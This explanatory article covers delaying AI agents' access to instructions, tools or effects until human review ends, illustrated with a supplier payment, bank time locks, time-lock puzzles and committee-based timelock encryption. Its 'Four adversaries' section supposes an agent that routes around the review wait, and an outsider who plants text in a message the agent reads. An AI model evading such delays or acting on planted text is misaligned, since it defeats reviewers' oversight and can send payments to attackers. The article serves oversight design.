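# Delaying what AI agents may read or do until a review is complete

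## What is withheld, from whom, and what releases it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as reading mail, editing records or sending payments. It can do in seconds what the people responsible for it need hours to check. One way to give them that time is to make the agent wait. A delay commitment is an arrangement, hard to undo once made, that withholds something from an agent until a stated condition is met. The condition may be that a set time has passed, that a reviewer has approved, or that nobody has objected by a deadline. Encryption, hardware, the way a payment system handles its queue, or law can enforce the delay. In every case it matters who could lift the delay early, and how.

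By the 1870s a good combination lock on a bank safe could hold off most burglars until morning. *A brief history of the time lock industry* recounts that robbers so began kidnapping the person who knew the combination, taking him to the safe and threatening him until he opened it. The remedy was the time lock, a clockwork device inside the door that blocks the bolts until a preset hour, even if someone dials the right combination.

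In May 1875 eight men broke into the home of Frederick Deland, cashier of the National Mahaiwe Bank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. According to his letter, quoted in The Berkshire Edge's *The perilous lives of Great Barrington’s 49th Regiment volunteers*, the bank's new time lock was installed on the Tuesday and the men came on the Friday. Deland told them about the lock, but their leader took him to the vault anyway. Deland opened the combination lock as ordered, but the time lock still held the bolts in place. On the way back the leader asked what the time lock was for, and Deland told him it was meant to prevent the kind of robbery they were attempting.

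Deland gave in to the threat and gave up everything he had, but the vault stayed shut because its lock would open only at a set hour, which he could not change. The robbers tied up his family, including his sick father, and left with some bonds from a desk. A year later, at Northfield, Minnesota, the acting cashier Joseph Lee Heywood told the James gang that a time lock held the safe. *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, by the OCC, the US bank regulator, reports that the safe was unlocked. The gang believed Heywood, never tried the door, and killed him. A delay protects the person who guards the lock only if the attacker knows about it beforehand and sees no point in coming.

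### The parts of a delay commitment

This section uses the same example for every kind of lock. An agent handles supplier invoices for a company. On Monday at 9:00, it receives a message that a supplier has changed banks. After a 48-hour review, the agent is to change the supplier's bank details on file and then pay it $250,000. The company's financial controller conducts the review to determine whether the message is genuine or forged. The review window, the period between submitting an item and the earliest moment it can take effect, ends on Wednesday at 9:00.

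| Part | Bank vault | Supplier payment |
|---|---|---|
| Thing withheld | Access to the vault | The order, the means to pay, or the payment itself |
| Holder of the lock | The mechanism inside the door | The system that keeps the order, the credential or the queue |
| Clock | Clockwork movements | A server's clock, or some substitute for it |
| Release condition (the test that opens the lock) | The hour has come and someone dials the combination | 48 hours have passed and, under some rules, the controller has approved or has not objected |
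| Reviewer | The officer who knows the combination | The financial controller |
| Default on silence (what happens if the reviewer says nothing before the window ends) | The door stays shut | Release or refusal, depending on the rule |
| Override (a path by which someone may shorten or lift the delay) | None before the set hour, short of force | For instance, a finance director who may release early |

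A delay can go wrong if its clock stops or the wrong person can set it. A stopped clock turns a delay into a permanent refusal, and Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* reports that bankers at first hesitated over a lock that would keep out authorized people as well as thieves. Makers responded by putting two or more independent clock movements in one lock, so that a single failure would not shut the owner out. Early time locks also let whoever wound the clockwork reach the dials that set the opening hour. Emory Stockwell's patent of 1876 addressed this weakness with a locked cover that had holes for the winding key, though the Circuit Court, D. Connecticut, in *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Norwich Nat. Bank* (1881), thought the idea too obvious to count as an invention. Software can have the same weakness, since an administrator who can move a server's clock forward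 can end a 48-hour wait at once.

Economists classify commitments by how hard they are to undo. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) defines a commitment device as an arrangement by which a person makes some of his own future choices more expensive, perhaps infinitely so. The device is hard if breaking it carries a real penalty and soft if the consequences are only psychological. A staff manual's request for a 48-hour wait is soft, while a shut vault is about as hard as a commitment can be. The definition covers only people guarding against their own weakness, not commitments made for their effect on others. It therefore excludes the banker's time lock, which restricts the banker in order to protect him from robbers. A delay on an AI agent binds both the agent and its owner, who may want to approve a payment without waiting on a busy day.

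### Instruction, capability, effect

A designer can withhold the instruction by keeping the order to pay and the new account number in an encrypted file until Wednesday. Until then, the agent cannot act on the instruction or plan around it. This works only if the content reaches the agent by no other route. If the agent can also read the supplier's message in a mailbox, encrypting the file withholds nothing, and the designer has to encrypt the message before the agent has access to it. Release is also final, because nobody can undo the agent's having read the text.

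The designer can also withhold a capability. The agent reads the order on Monday but lacks the payment tool, the credential that the bank requires, or access to a model able to do the job. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), use "capability" more narrowly, for an unforgeable ticket that proves its bearer may use a named object; here it also includes the tool and the model. Withholding a credential has no effect if the agent already holds another one for the same account. The credential that arrives on Wednesday may also permit more than the payment under review, unless it names the payee and the amount.

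The last option is to let the agent act and withhold the effect. The agent submits the payment on Monday, and the payment system accepts it and holds it. The controller can then inspect the exact transfer that will go out, whereas a plan might still change. This works only before the commit point, the last moment at which a system can still withhold an action's effect, and many actions have no usable interval before it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sorts actions into reversible, compensable (someone can make good the damage afterwards), pausable and irreversible, and observes that cancelling a tool call does not remove data already copied. In the supplier example, the hold has to cover the change of bank details as well as the payment. If the system holds the $250,000 but lets the new details go live on Monday, every other invoice from that supplier that falls due on Tuesday will be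 paid to the new account.

### Release rules when the reviewer is absent

A wait-only rule ends the delay when a set time has passed. Release on approval ends it when the reviewer approves. Release unless vetoed ends it at the close of the review window if nobody has vetoed the action. *A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), a catalogue of ways software agents and people share work in data-analysis tools, lists fixed delays, delays that depend on a metric, and delays until another party acknowledges the action. It does not list release unless vetoed, which combines a fixed delay with someone's right to stop the action before the delay ends.

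Now let the controller fall ill at 9:05 on Monday, with nobody to stand in for her.

Under the wait-only rule, the $250,000 goes out on Wednesday at 9:00. It would have gone out even if she had been at her desk and discovered a forgery, because the rule gives her time to review the payment but no power to stop it. She would need another channel for that, such as an override that cancels the payment.

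With release on approval, the payment is not made unless someone approves it. If the message was genuine, the supplier goes unpaid, and the company has to decide whether the request stays open indefinitely or lapses. *Right to History* (2026), a design for controlling and recording what agents do, treats a hold that times out as rejected. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for the same kind of control, requires a configurable time limit on every deferred action. A time limit alone does not determine whether the action is released or rejected when time runs out. If it is released, the company has a veto rule, even if it calls the rule something else.

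With release unless vetoed, the payment goes out on Wednesday, exactly as under wait-only. The two rules differ only while someone is watching.

An attacker must therefore obtain a yes under an approval rule, but under a veto rule he need only prevent a no for 48 hours, and keeping the controller busy may be enough. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a surge of flagged incidents could overwhelm human reviewers, who are few and whose numbers cannot grow in an emergency. Such a surge would create a backlog under an approval rule, but under a veto rule anything the reviewers had not read would take effect. This is probably a decisive reason to require approval for a payment to a new account. The case for approval is weaker where refusal does harm of its own, as with an urgent security repair, or where one obstructive reviewer could block everything by staying silent.

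Designers can also combine the rules, as vault makers did. James Sargent, whose firm supplied the Great Barrington lock, put a time lock and a combination lock on the same bolts, each working independently. In his patent, which the Circuit Court quotes, he explains that anyone who can frighten the holder of the combination can get past a combination lock alone, while a time lock alone lets anyone in after the set hour. The payment example could likewise combine a minimum wait with approval. The controller may sign on Monday at noon, but no money moves until Wednesday, and she can change her mind before then.

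### Four adversaries

An agent may work against the delay without being malicious. A program that pursues the goal "get the supplier paid" may treat the wait as an obstacle and look for a way around it. The delay holds only if the agent has no other route to the same action. Credential confinement is meant to ensure this by keeping the key or token for an action with the gate that checks approval, out of the agent's reach. Even if one action is perfectly locked, the agent can still take others in the meantime, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* points out about the hours between an alarm and the human response.

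An outsider may steer the agent, for instance by planting text in a message that the agent reads. He has no access to the company's systems but does not need it, because the agent has access. He exploits the reviewer's reliance on evidence from the agent. If the controller checks the new account number against the agent's summary of the message, she is only comparing the forged number with a copy of it. She needs a source that the outsider could not have altered, such as a telephone number that was on file before Monday.

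An insider in a hurry may override the delay without meaning any harm. For example, a finance director might do so at the end of a quarter because a supplier is threatening to stop deliveries. The delay depends on people using overrides rarely and for good reason, which is doubtful when the person who gains from speed also decides on exceptions. Stockwell's locked cover suggests a remedy, which is to have one person keep the system running and a different person control changes to the release time.

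Lastly, the reviewer may be dishonest or careless. She may take a bribe, or approve a request without opening it after handling dozens that afternoon. Both produce a valid approval without a review, so they look the same from outside. A second reviewer helps against bribery, but helps less against carelessness if each reviewer assumes the other has checked the request.

### Keys, hashes, signatures and shares

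Several of the locks rely on cryptography. Encryption scrambles a text so that only someone with the right key, in practice a very long number, can restore it. Some systems use the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Others use a pair of keys, so that anyone can encrypt with the public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. A modern key commonly has 256 binary digits, which gives 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys, far too many to try.

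A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. If the controller approves the hash of a payment order and someone then alters a digit of the account number, the order's new hash doesn't match the approved one and the approval does not apply. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls for a rule with the same effect. In its example of a claims process, a $7,200 revision stops a payment that an earlier decision had allowed.

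A signer computes a digital signature from a text, or more often from its hash, with her private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone used the controller's key to sign this exact order, but not that the controller read the order or was present.

Secret sharing divides a key among several people so that a set number of them, the threshold, can recover it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. For example, to let any two of three people recover the secret 7, one can draw a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7 and has a random slope, say 3, and give the three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, while lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real schemes do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, which makes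 every secret equally likely to someone who holds only one point. For a threshold of *t*, they replace the line with a curve of degree *t* − 1, which *t* points determine. Related methods let the group sign or decrypt jointly without assembling the key in one place.

Sargent had built a mechanical version by 1868. According to the patent text reproduced by the Hagley Museum, the owner of a vault with two locks could set them so that either one opened the door, in case the other broke, or so that both holders had to be present, in case robbers seized one. Raising any threshold involves the same trade-off, because it gives more protection against force and bribery but makes illness and lost keys harder to cope with.

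None of these tools measures time. A key can open a file at any time, and a signature is valid as soon as someone makes it. A 48-hour cryptographic delay therefore needs another way to make people wait, which could be a long computation.

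## Time-lock puzzles: delay by forced computation

A time-lock puzzle is a ciphertext that opens only after a long chain of computing steps. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not shorten the work. The sender can make a puzzle in a fraction of a second. After that, the delay does not depend on the sender, on anyone guarding a key, or on a server clock that an administrator could move forward. In the supplier example, the puzzle hides the instruction, which includes the order to pay and the new account number. The agent receives the puzzle on Monday at 9:00 and needs 48 hours of computation to read the instruction.

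In 1993 Timothy May proposed sending messages into the future by leaving them with a trusted party, who would release them on a set date. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, looked for a way to do this without a trusted party. They first reject encrypting the message with a key so short that one computer needs about 48 hours to find it by trial. A thousand computers could split the search and finish in about three minutes, and even a single computer might find the key in the first hour.

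### Repeated squaring and the sender's shortcut

Their own construction uses arithmetic modulo *n*, in which one keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. It has five steps:

1. The sender picks two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *n*.
2. She estimates how many squarings modulo *n* the solver can do per second and multiplies by the desired delay in seconds. The result is *t*, the length of the chain.
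3. She encrypts the message with an ordinary random key *K*, long enough that nobody can find it by search.
4. She picks a random number *a* below *n*, computes *b* = *a*<sup>2^*t*</sup> mod *n*, and masks the key by adding *b* to it modulo *n*.
5. She publishes *n*, *a*, *t*, the masked key and the encrypted message, and erases everything else, including *p* and *q*.

The solver needs *b* to subtract it from the masked key. Without factoring *n*, the fastest known way to compute *b* is to start with *a* and square *t* times, keeping only the remainder modulo *n* each time. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so the result is *a*<sup>2^*t*</sup> modulo *n*.

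The sender can skip the chain because she knows *p* and *q*. If *a* shares no factor with *n*, raising it to the power (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) gives 1 modulo *n*, so the powers repeat from there. She can therefore replace the enormous exponent 2<sup>*t*</sup> with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

If *p* = 11 and *q* = 23, then *n* = 253 and (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1) = 220. With *a* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver starts at 2 and squares ten times modulo 253, getting 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202 and 71. The 3 appears because 16 squared is 256, which is 253 + 3. The sender divides 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 by 220, keeps the remainder 144, and computes 2<sup>144</sup> mod 253, which is also 71. If the key is 100, she publishes 171, and the solver subtracts 71 to recover it.

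The shortcut saves almost nothing with numbers this small, but it saves far more in the 48-hour review. Suppose the solver can do one million squarings a second. Then *t*, the number of squarings it can do in 48 hours (172,800 seconds), is about 1.73 × 10<sup>11</sup>. If *n* has 2,048 binary digits, the sender's reduced exponent has at most 2,048 as well, so she needs at most about 4,000 multiplications. These take about four thousandths of a second at the solver's speed.

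### Steps are not seconds

The sender chooses the exact number of squarings but has to guess how long they will take. A solver ten times faster than she assumed opens the puzzle in 4.8 hours, at 13:48 on Monday. Rivest and colleagues thought this uncertainty tolerable because the fastest single computer an intelligence agency could buy was only a small constant factor faster than a consumer's.

Rivest tested the idea in 1999 with LCS35, a puzzle for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He meant it to take 35 years to solve, and a time capsule was to be opened when it was solved. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest explained that he set the puzzle's length by starting from 3,000 squarings a second, an estimate for a Java program in 1999. He assumed that speeds would grow by 22% a year until 2012 and by 7.5% a year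 after that, which came to about 80 trillion squarings in all. The Kurzweil Library's *MIT computational puzzle still unsolved after more than a decade* reports that Rivest at one point expected the solution to take longer than 35 years, because computers were not speeding up as fast as he had predicted.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019. His computation took three and a half years on an ordinary Intel processor, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, but Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives three years and three months. Fabrot used only one of the processor's cores, according to *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle*. A team called Cryptophage needed only two months and finished less than a month after him. They used an FPGA, a chip whose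 circuits the user can configure, and a new squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk.

Dividing 80 trillion squarings by these times gives an average of 720,000 to 780,000 a second for Fabrot, depending on the source, and about 15 million for Cryptophage. Rivest's growth rates imply only about 195,000 a second for 2034, the puzzle's final year. A single core in an office computer was therefore already about four times as fast as he had assumed for that year, and the FPGA was about twenty times as fast as that core. Neither solver had found a way to avoid the squarings. MIT CSAIL quotes Rivest as saying that the resources needed for each one had fallen much further than he predicted.

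Hardware designers later worked on speeding up this computation because some blockchain projects wanted to use it too. The winner of a 2019 contest, reported in Supranational's *FPGA Competition Round 2*, needed 28.6 nanoseconds per squaring with a 1,024-bit modulus. The speaker in *Hardware Accelerated RSA*, a talk on chips for this kind of arithmetic, expected a custom chip to take less than 10 nanoseconds. These speeds would affect the 48-hour puzzle as follows.

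| Solver | Squarings per second | Time to open the 48-hour puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | 1.8 years |
| Fabrot's processor core | about 780,000 | 62 hours |
| The speed the sender assumed | 1 million | 48 hours |
| Cryptophage's FPGA | about 15 million | 3.2 hours |
| Contest winner, 2019 (shorter modulus) | about 35 million | 82 minutes |
| Custom chip, as its designers expected | over 100 million | under 29 minutes |

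Rivest and colleagues noted in 1996 that a solver could do some of the work within each squaring in parallel. Mert, Ozturk and Savas (2020), in *Low-Latency ASIC Algorithms of Modular Squaring of Large Integers for VDF Evaluation*, designed chip algorithms to do as much of this work in parallel as possible. Wesolowski and Williams (2020), in *Lower bounds for the depth of modular squaring*, proved that for 2,048-digit inputs a signal must pass through at least 12 logic gates in a row. If each gate takes ten picoseconds, a squaring takes at least 0.12 nanoseconds, which is too low a bound to help in choosing *t*.

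The sender can choose *t* for the fastest solver she considers plausible, but then honest users with slower hardware wait longer. A puzzle that takes Cryptophage's FPGA 48 hours would take the company's own core, at a million squarings a second, 30 days. The practical answer is to give honest users fast hardware too. Supranational's *About VDFs* suggests that an attacker should be no more than about ten times faster than the general public. Even then, a puzzle that takes the fastest solver at least 48 hours could take an ordinary one 20 days.

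Rivest designed the replacement puzzle, CSAIL2019, for much faster machines. It requires 2<sup>56</sup> squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35, with a 3,072-digit modulus, according to ScienceBlogs' *ron rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019). MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives an expected solving time of at least 15 years. A machine would have to average 150 million squarings a second to solve it in 15 years.

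### What is proved about shortcuts

Better hardware makes each step faster. A mathematical shortcut that skipped steps would be worse, because no choice of *t* could compensate for it. The formal security definition in *Time-Delayed Publicly Verifiable Quantum Computation for Classical Verifiers* (2026) therefore lets the adversary prepare for longer than the delay before receiving the puzzle, then use many processors on it for less than the delay. The puzzle is secure if the adversary still cannot guess which of two possible messages it contains appreciably better than chance.

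Nobody has proved that repeated squaring meets this definition, but in 2020 two groups showed that, in restricted models of computation, speeding up the squarings is as hard as factoring *n*.

In *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments*, Katz, Loss and Xu consider a solver that can only multiply or invert numbers it already has, and must record every step. Everything it produces is a power of *a*, and anyone can work out the exponent from the record. One step can at most double the largest exponent so far, so after fewer than *t* steps every exponent is below 2<sup>*t*</sup>. If the solver still arrives at *a*<sup>2^*t*</sup>, it has found a second, smaller exponent that gives the same number. In the group they use, four times the difference between the two exponents is a multiple of (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1), and a known algorithm quickly recovers *p* and *q* from any such multiple.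 In the toy puzzle, the sender likewise reached 71 with the exponent 144 instead of 1,024, and the difference, 880, is 4 × 220.

In *Generically Speeding-Up Repeated Squaring is Equivalent to Factoring*, Rotem and Segev let the solver add, subtract and divide as well, but not see the digits of the numbers it handles. They also prove that a solver who takes too few steps cannot distinguish the result from a random number, which matters because the mask must look random to hide the key. Katz and colleagues could not extend their proof to this stronger property.

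Real computers have access to a number's digits, which can make some computations easier. Rotem and Segev give the example of the Jacobi symbol, which is easy to compute from the digits but as hard as factoring to compute without them. Puzzles don't call for this kind of output, so the example is more a warning than a refutation. Katz and colleagues found that if the solver has to account only for its final answer, and not for each step, no proof of this kind can exist unless factoring is easy. The theorems make it unlikely that anyone will find a shortcut by rearranging the multiplications. The absence of other shortcuts and the hardness of factoring are both assumptions.

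### Delay functions with a quickly checked answer

Someone who doesn't know the factors of *n* can check a claimed value of 2<sup>2^*t*</sup> mod *n* only by repeating all the squarings. A verifiable delay function (VDF) takes a set number of sequential steps to compute, but its result comes with a proof that anyone can check quickly. Pietrzak and Wesolowski each devised such a proof for repeated squaring, and Boneh, Bünz and Fisch compare the two in a survey.

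In Wesolowski's version, the solver first announces the result, and the checker replies with a random prime. The solver divides 2<sup>*t*</sup> by this prime and sends back *a* raised to the quotient. The checker raises that number to the prime, multiplies by *a* raised to the remainder, and should get the announced result. In the toy case, suppose the prime is 7. Since 1,024 = 7 × 146 + 2, the solver sends 2<sup>146</sup> mod 253, which is 31. The checker computes 31<sup>7</sup> × 2<sup>2</sup> mod 253 and gets 71, the announced result. With numbers of realistic size, a solver who had made up the result could not answer correctly, because he could not have predicted the prime. The details are easy to get wrong, and Boneh and colleagues describe an attack on a natural but incorrect implementation.

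A VDF could delay the payment, but it could not replace the puzzle for withholding the order, because it hides nothing. The payment system would refuse to release the $250,000 until it received the result of 1.73 × 10<sup>11</sup> squarings, starting from the hash of the payment order. Nobody could begin before the order's text existed, and any change to the text would mean starting again. The hardware gap would remain, and so would the danger from anyone who knows the factors of *n*, unless the designer used a mathematical structure whose size nobody knows. Such structures exist, though Rotem and Segev point out that cryptographers have studied them less.

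Some alternatives to squaring have already had problems. The Ethereum Foundation wanted a VDF to improve its blockchain's random numbers. In 2023 a report analysed MinRoot, one candidate, and Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues acknowledged in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that the foundation had difficulty building a working VDF.

### Quantum computers

A sufficiently large quantum computer could factor *n* and skip the chain. Osadnik, Kaviani and colleagues (2025) report in *Papercraft* that quantum algorithms break every known practical VDF. The risk is smaller for a 48-hour puzzle than for an encrypted archive, because an attacker would need the quantum computer during the review window. Copying the puzzle now and waiting ten years for the machine would gain him nothing, since the agent will have read the order long before. A puzzle meant to last until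 2034 is more exposed.

Repeated hashing is one possible replacement. Rotem and Segev note that it is provably sequential if one treats the hash as a random function. But the sender must do as much work as the solver, though she can do it in parallel. With a thousand processors, she could compute a thousand short chains in about three minutes, then use the end of each chain to encrypt the start of the next. The solver would have to compute the chains in order, which would take 48 hours. A company could do this for an occasional large payment, but hardly for every invoice.

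Most other proposals use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody knows a fast quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. In 2023 Lai and Malavolta proposed a new assumption, that no one can speed up a repeated lattice-based hash by working in parallel. Peikert and Tang (2024) broke this assumption in *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work*, and came close to breaking the scheme that Lai and Malavolta had built on it. Osadnik and colleagues have since implemented a VDF based on lattices.

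A lattice-based time-lock puzzle followed in 2025. It works with any sequential function, so it does not depend on a single candidate, but it also assumes that noisy linear equations are hard to solve. The sender's work grows with the square root of *t*, or with the logarithm of *t* after a one-time public preparation. For the 48-hour puzzle, the square root is about 416,000, but each unit of work is much heavier than a squaring. *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) describes such approaches as plausibly safe if both the lattice assumption and the sequential function hold up against quantum algorithms. It also studies puzzles that are themselves quantum states, a more distant possibility. After what happened to the 2023 assumption, it would be rash to trust a new one with a large payment until others have spent some years attacking it.

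### Who kept the factors, and who starts the chain

A sender who keeps *p* and *q* can open the puzzle at any time in a few thousandths of a second, and so can anyone who copies them. This is why Rivest and colleagues have her erase them. In the supplier example, the agent must not be able to read the machine that makes the puzzle or the unencrypted copy of the order that the controller reviews. Each order should also have its own *n*, so that one leak does not open every pending order.

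A solver who knows *n* and *a* before the puzzle arrives can start early. Rivest and colleagues say that always using *a* = 2 should be safe in practice, but in their construction each puzzle has a new *n*. If the company reused both numbers, an agent that had run the chain once would already know the mask for every later puzzle of the same length. Choosing a new random *a* when each order is submitted prevents this.

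A more ordinary problem is that the computation may start late. Rivest and colleagues point out that a ten-year puzzle left untouched for five years opens fifteen years after it was made. If the company's server starts on Tuesday at 9:00, the agent reads the order on Thursday, and if nobody starts the computation, the supplier never gets paid. Fifty locked orders a week would also keep about 14 processor cores busy around the clock. *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles* (2023) proposes outsourcing the computation to helpers, who are paid through a smart contract (a program on a blockchain). Rivest and colleagues thought puzzles best suited to delays of under a month. For exact timing, they preferred trusted parties who publish secrets on schedule, which is the idea behind timelock encryption.

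Even if the chain starts on time and runs at the speed the sender assumed, a puzzle on its own enforces a wait-only rule: it opens once the squarings are done, whether or not anyone has reviewed anything. Unless the designer has combined the puzzle with a key that only reviewers can release, a controller who discovers a forgery on Tuesday cannot stop the agent from solving it, because the agent already has everything it needs to finish the squarings. She has to take away the agent's means of paying before Wednesday at 9:00.

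## Timed release by a committee that publishes keys on schedule

In 1993, May proposed that a trusted party store messages until their release dates. That party could read the messages, lose them, or take a bribe to hand them over early. In later designs, owners keep their messages and the trusted party only publishes a key on each date. Anyone can encrypt a message to a date before its key is published. This is called timelock encryption. Its modern form replaces the single trusted party with a committee, so that no member can open a message alone.

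Rivest and colleagues suggested in 1996 that several agents could share the secret. In 2006 Rabin and Thorpe designed a service in which several parties would jointly create the keys and release them on schedule, but Gailly, Melissaris and Romailler (2023) knew of no one who had deployed it. Their own scheme, tlock, needs no new service because it uses signatures that the League of Entropy was already publishing for another purpose.

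### A signature that doubles as a key

The League of Entropy is a group of companies, universities and foundations whose servers run a program called drand. The servers publish a new random number at regular intervals, for uses such as lotteries and blockchains. They produce each number by jointly signing the round number, a counter that goes up by one every interval.

The link between signing and encryption comes from identity-based encryption, for which Boneh and Franklin published a scheme in 2001. Any string, such as an email address, can serve as a public key, and a trusted party with a master secret computes the matching private key. In Boneh and Franklin's scheme, that private key is also a valid BLS signature on the string. tlock uses a round number as the string, so the League's signature on that number is the private key for everything encrypted to that round.

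The scheme uses points on an elliptic curve, which one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the multiplied point to the number. Simplified a little, tlock has four steps:

1. **Setup.** The members jointly generate a secret number *s* in such a way that each gets a share and nobody ever sees *s* itself. They publish *P* = *sG*, where *G* is a fixed public point.
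2. **Sealing.** The sender encrypts her message with an ordinary key. She hashes the chosen round number to a point *H*, picks a secret random number *r*, and computes a mask from *r*, *P* and *H*. She hides the key with the mask and publishes the result together with *U* = *rG*.
3. **Signing.** When the round arrives, each member multiplies *H* by his own share. Any threshold of these partial signatures combine into the full signature, *sH*.
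4. **Opening.** Anyone who has the ciphertext computes the mask from *U* and *sH*, and recovers the key.

Both sides get the same mask because of a pairing, an operation *e* on two points that satisfies *e*(*aG*, *bH*) = *e*(*G*, *H*)<sup>*ab*</sup>. The sender computes *e*(*P*, *H*)<sup>*r*</sup> without knowing *s*, and the opener computes *e*(*U*, *sH*) without knowing *r*. Both equal *e*(*G*, *H*)<sup>*rs*</sup>. In the full scheme, the sender derives *r* from the key and a random value, so the opener can recompute *r* and reject an altered ciphertext.

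The arithmetic can be shown with small numbers, using plain multiplication in place of the pairing. In the earlier secret-sharing example, the secret is 7, the shares are 10, 13 and 16, and any two members suffice. Suppose *G* is 2, so that *P* is 14, and the round number hashes to 5. The sender picks *r* = 4, publishes *U* = 8, and gets the mask 4 × 14 × 5 = 280. When the round arrives, the first two members multiply 5 by their shares and get 50 and 65. The line through (1, 50) and (2, 65) crosses the vertical axis at 35, which is 7 × 5, so they have produced the signature without reconstructing the 7. The opener then computes 8 × 35 = 280, the same mask. With ordinary numbers, anyone could find the secret by dividing 14 by 2, but curve points make that division impractical.

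Everything the sender needs from the League is public, so she can encrypt a message without contacting any member. The members sign the same round number however many people have encrypted to it. They do not know that a particular company's payment order exists, so they cannot single it out.

Timed release with drand became possible only after a change in what the network signs. The League's original network signed each round number together with the previous signature, so nobody could know what the members would sign more than one round ahead. Gailly and colleagues explained in a 2023 talk that the newer "unchained" mode signs only the round number. That mode reached the League's main network on 1 March 2023.

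### Addressing the 48-hour seal

The League's current network for this purpose, quicknet, completes a round every 3 seconds, so the company seals the payment order to the round 57,600 ahead, which is due 48 hours later. drand's *quicknet is live* (2023) gives the network's starting time, which corresponds to 15:09:27 UTC on 23 August 2023. If the Monday is 5 October 2026 and the company works in UTC, 9:00 falls on round 32,795,812 and the company seals the order to round 32,853,412.

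An agent cannot gain access early by moving the clock forward on the company's server, because access depends on the signature rather than the server's date. The committee members' own clocks do matter, but drand's *Security Model* requires them to agree only roughly and states that synchronized servers normally differ by less than a second.

The company's own mistakes can still defeat the seal. Anyone who learns *r* can compute the mask, so the machine that seals the order has to erase *r*, just as the maker of a puzzle has to erase the factors. The company also needs the League's genuine public key. If someone substitutes his own key, he can read the orders before their release time, which is why drand advises developers to write the public key into their code. After Wednesday at 9:00, anyone with a copy of the ciphertext can read the supplier's account details, unless the company encrypted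 the order to the agent's own public key before sealing it.

### Who holds the shares

Gailly and colleagues counted 23 nodes (the members' servers) in 2023, with a threshold of 13. In October of that year, drand put quicknet's threshold at 12 of 22 nodes and expected it to rise as members joined. More recent sources count organizations instead of nodes, and their figures differ. The League of Entropy's *Providing publicly verifiable Decentralized Randomness as a Service* gave "over twenty" in September 2024, while drand's *Join us as a partner!* gave 15 in July 2026, which may be out of date. Neither gives a threshold. Some organizations also run more than one node. The 2023 talk listed 21 nodes at 18 organizations. Twelve nodes may therefore belong to fewer than twelve independent parties, and a company that relies on the network should ask who those parties are.

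Romailler, McClurg and colleagues told the members in *Announcing Randamu!* that Protocol Labs, a software company, had maintained drand for four years and then spun off the team as a separate company, Randamu. In May 2025 Randamu launched the Threshold Association, a Swiss non-profit (Randamu, 2025). The association's *Advancing Threshold Cryptography* describes it as operating and maintaining the League. Some of the funding comes from Filecoin, a data-storage network that depends on the random numbers and lists a grant of $31,000 for distributing them and for renewing the members' shares every quarter. The members don't charge anyone for running their nodes, so a company sealing its payment orders has no contract obliging anyone to publish Wednesday's signature.

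### Opening too early

Any group of members that meets the threshold can sign a future round early. If they sign Wednesday's round number on Monday and pass the signature to the agent, the agent can read the order immediately. This would leave no public trace, because a BLS signature depends only on the message and the key, so the signature published on Wednesday would be identical to the one made on Monday. The same group can also combine their shares to compute *s*, which opens every future round.

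The members defend against a thief by resharing, which replaces all the shares but keeps the same secret. In the toy example, they could draw a new line that still crosses the axis at 7 but has a slope of 5, which gives the first two members 12 and 17. A thief who combined the first member's old share, 10, with the second member's new share, 17, would draw a line that crosses at 3 and get the wrong secret. He has to steal a full threshold of shares between one resharing and the next. Resharing does not help once someone has *s*, because the secret and its public key stay the same. To shut him out, the members would need to set up a new network with a new key.

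The threshold also gives little protection if the software is faulty. *drand v2.0 security post-mortem* (McClurg, 2025) describes a flaw that drand's developers introduced in June 2024 and a League member reported in February 2025. It let one node's operator give commands on behalf of the others. A rogue operator could have run repeated resharings, accepting the new terms for everyone, removing members and lowering the threshold until he could recover the whole key. Reviewers who read every line of a 70,000-line change and auditors who checked the cryptography all missed the flaw. The developers released a fix the day after the report. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited the flaw on any major network, because many people would have seen the membership changing. That is reasonable evidence about this attack, but it does not apply to members who quietly pool their shares.

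A large quantum computer could compute *s* from the public key, again without leaving a trace. The League's public key has been available since 2023 and is the same for every order, so an attacker could break it once, in advance, and then open each new order as soon as he received it. With puzzles, he would have to factor a new *n* for each order within its 48 hours. Gailly and colleagues found few quantum-resistant schemes that could replace the signatures. In documentation updated in April 2026, Cloudflare, one of the organizations that set up the network, still listed a quantum-resistant version as something to investigate.

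### Opening late or never

With a threshold of 12 out of 22 nodes, the network stops when 11 are offline. The next signature then does not appear, which everyone can see, and the order stays sealed. An attacker could try to cause this by flooding the nodes with traffic, but according to drand, the attack would have to block them completely, because otherwise a single working node could collect the partial signatures one by one.

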